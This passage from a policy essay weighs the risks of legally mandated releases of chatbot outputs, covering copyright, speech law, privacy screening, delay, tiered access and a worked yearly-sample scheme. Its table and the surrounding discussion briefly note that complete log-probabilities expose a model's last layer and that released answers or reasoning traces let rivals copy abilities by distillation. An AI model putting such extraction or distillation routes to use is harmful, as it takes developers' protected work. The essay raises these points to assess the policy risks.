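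Other people's copyright is also an obstacle, because a developer cannot license text it does not own. As part of the lawsuits it faces alongside OpenAI, Microsoft searched 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot. Only 24 responses shared at least 30 words with one of the books in the case, but 59,545 logs, or 0.7 per cent, shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* that the sample consisted of conversations mentioning the publishers' websites, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. Users also own the copyright in stories, letters and code they wrote and pasted into a chat. A legislature could create an exception for mandated releases, but copyright treaties allow such exceptions only if they do not unreasonably harm authors.

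American developers could also object that a mandate compels speech, as xAI does in its challenge to California's disclosure law. Courts more readily accept rules requiring businesses to state uncontroversial facts. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court now considering xAI's case ruled against a California law that required social networks to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answers are the developer's speech. In a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that they were protected speech.

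### Choosing the material

The risks depend most on which kind of derivative developers share. The table gives a rough judgement for each kind, based on the experiments in earlier sections. These judgements apply when the teacher model is closed and more capable than the best open models.

| Material released | Reconstructing weights | Copying ability | Leaking private or copyrighted text |
|---|---|---|---|
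| Real conversations, text only | No known method | Low to moderate, since most are ordinary requests | High, mostly from what users typed |
| Answers to prompts written for the release, text only | No known method | Depends on the prompts | Low, though some answers will contain memorised text |
| The same answers with the top 20 log-probabilities | Too little information to recover the last layer | Higher than for text alone | Slightly higher, since the scores can reveal details of the prompt |
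| The same answers with complete log-probabilities | Exposes the last layer, up to an unknown transformation | Higher than for text alone | At least as high as with the top 20 |
| The same answers with reasoning traces | No known method | High for difficult problems | Depends on what the prompts contain |
| Embeddings of public text | No known method | High for the embedding model, but adds little if it is on sale | Low, except for pages since taken down |
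| Embeddings of private text | No known method | As for public text | High |
| Synthetic training problems | No known method | High | Low if the generator saw no private data |
| Synthetic versions of private records | No known method | Usually low, but depends on the subject | High for unusual people; low with strict differential privacy |

Restricting a release to text removes the known threat to the weights and reduces how much ability other models can gain from it. Researchers would lose a way to detect unannounced model changes, though a shortened ranking of likely tokens could preserve it without exposing the last layer. Leaving out reasoning traces would be a greater loss, because small developers now value them most. It would also make it harder for auditors to see how a model reached a bad answer. Full traces from a leading model are still poorly suited to public release, because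 OpenAI found that they transfer more skill at long tasks than summaries do.

### Delay, scope and screening

Delaying the release of a model's derivatives makes copying its abilities less valuable, because other models catch up in the meantime. If open models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated, a file released a year after a model's launch would give distillers little cyber ability that they couldn't get from an open model. The delay of one to three months in the analog-model proposal would usually be too short. Upadhyay and colleagues compare their mandate with generic medicines, which rivals can sell once the patent on the original expires. But a drug patent can last 20 years, so the comparison supports a much longer wait than they propose.

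Delaying publication does nothing to protect private individuals. It may even reveal more about them, because publishers would have to anticipate better tools for identifying people in the file, and those tools improve faster than redaction does. Delay also reduces the benefits of sharing. Small developers get older training data, and an auditor who finds a dangerous fault a year later may be examining a model the company has already withdrawn. Google's old search dataset is an example of delay hurting rivals, although its strict filter probably did more damage.

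Regulators can also limit the duty to certain developers. The Google orders apply to one dominant company, while the transparency bill in Congress uses thresholds for users and computing power. Exempting small developers would protect those whose main asset is a specialised dataset. Open Future wants the EU to treat foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, as "core platform services" under the Digital Markets Act. That would concentrate obligations on the companies with the most market power. These companies also tend to have the most capable models, so the rule would cover the outputs with the greatest public value and the greatest risk.

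A regulator worried mainly about dangerous abilities could instead require publication only once an open model matches the developer's. This would keep the extra risk from copied abilities low, but rivals would also gain little.

Screening can remove too little or too much. Masking names left personal details in WildChat, while OpenAI's redactions angered a judge and Google's filter removed most of the useful searches. A 30-person threshold like Google's would not work for chatbots, because that many people almost never type the same long prompt. The company that holds the data usually does the screening, and it may have reasons other than privacy to delete a lot. A better rule would require the company to record each type of deletion and let an independent examiner inspect a random sample of the originals.

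### Choosing the recipients

Restricting access lowers every risk, because regulators know who has the data and can punish misuse. For example, the publishers in the OpenAI case hold a copy under court supervision, and Google's rivals will receive data under contract. A stricter arrangement would keep the data on a secure server, where researchers could run their analyses but take away only the results. That would suit a study of how many people ask chatbots for medical advice, but it would be useless to a start-up that wanted to train and sell a model.

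Vetting would also have to catch deceptive applicants. MiniMax reportedly used a shell company to collect answers from American models, and a similar shell company could apply for data by posing as a small competitor. Regulators would need to check who owns each applicant and who provides its computing power. Even then, a hacker could steal the file from an approved recipient.

A mandate could set different levels of access for different material, an arrangement known as tiering. It could make answers to harmless test questions public, let approved researchers analyse real conversations on a secure server, and give complete log-probabilities only to government testers. Each group might get less than it wants. Someone would also have to decide which tier each dataset belongs in, and developers would have an interest in arguing for the most restrictive one.

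### Is public release ever safe enough?

Opponents of any public mandate can point out that publication is permanent, while the risks keep changing. Newer language models are much better at identifying people in masked interviews. Training a student model on harmless science answers also improved its hazardous abilities, which a screener could not have predicted from reading the answers. The National Taxpayers Union, an American advocacy group, made a similar argument against sharing Google's whole search index and related data, warning that people can sometimes recover sensitive search histories despite anonymisation.

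This argument is strong for private conversations and for reasoning traces from the most capable models, but much weaker for material that anyone can already buy or reproduce, such as embeddings of a public encyclopedia made with a commercially available model. A mandate limited to such material could be safe, but might not be worth having.

People who favour wide release worry instead that a limited version will comply with the law and achieve nothing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute criticised Mehta for cutting back the government's proposed data-sharing plan, arguing that in complex technology markets a good idea can become ineffective once a court weakens it. Google's European dataset supports that concern. Vetting also shuts out sceptics who want to check the results.

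But restricted access can be useful. The Commission made the EU search data much more detailed while keeping it behind contracts and audits. Nobody will know how well that works until rivals have used the data, and the first data is not due until January. The result will be more informative about competition than about accountability, because the recipients are companies trying to improve their products.

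### A yearly sample, step by step

Suppose a legislature orders the developer of a leading closed chatbot to publish a sample of the chatbot's outputs every year so the public can check their accuracy.

The regulator first has to decide where the prompts will come from. Real conversations would show what people ask but compromise their privacy, so the regulator has its own staff write prompts on the same topics. These prompts miss the odd and badly worded requests that often cause chatbots to make mistakes. To recover some of that evidence, the regulator lets approved researchers study real conversations on a secure server, under separate rules.

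The regulator chooses 10,000 answers for the public file. If 1 per cent of all answers contain a serious error, a random sample of that size will usually give an estimate between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. A sample of a million would narrow the range to between 0.98 and 1.02 per cent, but the added precision hardly matters to the public, and distillers would get a hundred times as much material. The smaller sample is bad at finding rare failures, though, with only about a 10 per cent chance of including a fault that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

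The developer publishes the text of each answer, the date and the exact version of the model. It leaves out log-probabilities and reasoning traces, so outsiders cannot see how confident the model was or where its reasoning went wrong. The regulator excludes questions close to weapons research or hacking and asks a government laboratory to test those subjects privately, so the public has to trust the laboratory's summary.

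Next, the developer compares the answers with its training data. At the rates Aerni and colleagues found in everyday writing tasks, about 250 of the 10,000 answers would contain a 100-character string that also appears online, and perhaps one would contain a 1,000-character string. Staff can review that many by hand, replacing each copyrighted passage with a note of its source and length. An independent examiner then checks a sample of the deletions. Without that check, the developer could remove embarrassing answers and claim they were copyrighted.

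The regulator sets a delay of three months, which is long enough for the review and lets customers learn about errors while they are still using the model. A year's delay would make the file less useful to distillers, but they gain little from 10,000 ordinary answers anyway. The licence lets anyone copy the file and train on it, except for third-party material. A ban on training would be almost impossible to enforce against anonymous readers and would mostly deter honest researchers.

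The developer could still cheat by treating the regulator's prompts differently from customers' prompts. To check for this, the regulator sends 500 of the same prompts through ordinary customer accounts and compares the error rates. If customers received wrong answers 5 per cent of the time, the estimate from 500 prompts could easily be off by 2 percentage points, so the comparison would catch crude cheating but not a slight improvement in the answers given to the regulator. The regulator also writes new prompts every year so that the developer doesn't benefit from training on the old ones.

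Some risk remains because the search may miss a paraphrased secret or a passage from a source outside the indexed training data, and a future technique may extract something from the text that nobody can find today. The yearly files also add up to 100,000 answers after a decade, although most will come from obsolete models. A well-funded distiller gains almost nothing from the file beyond what a paid account provides. A small developer also gains little, so a legislature that also wanted to help competitors would have to accept more risk or give them restricted access to better data.
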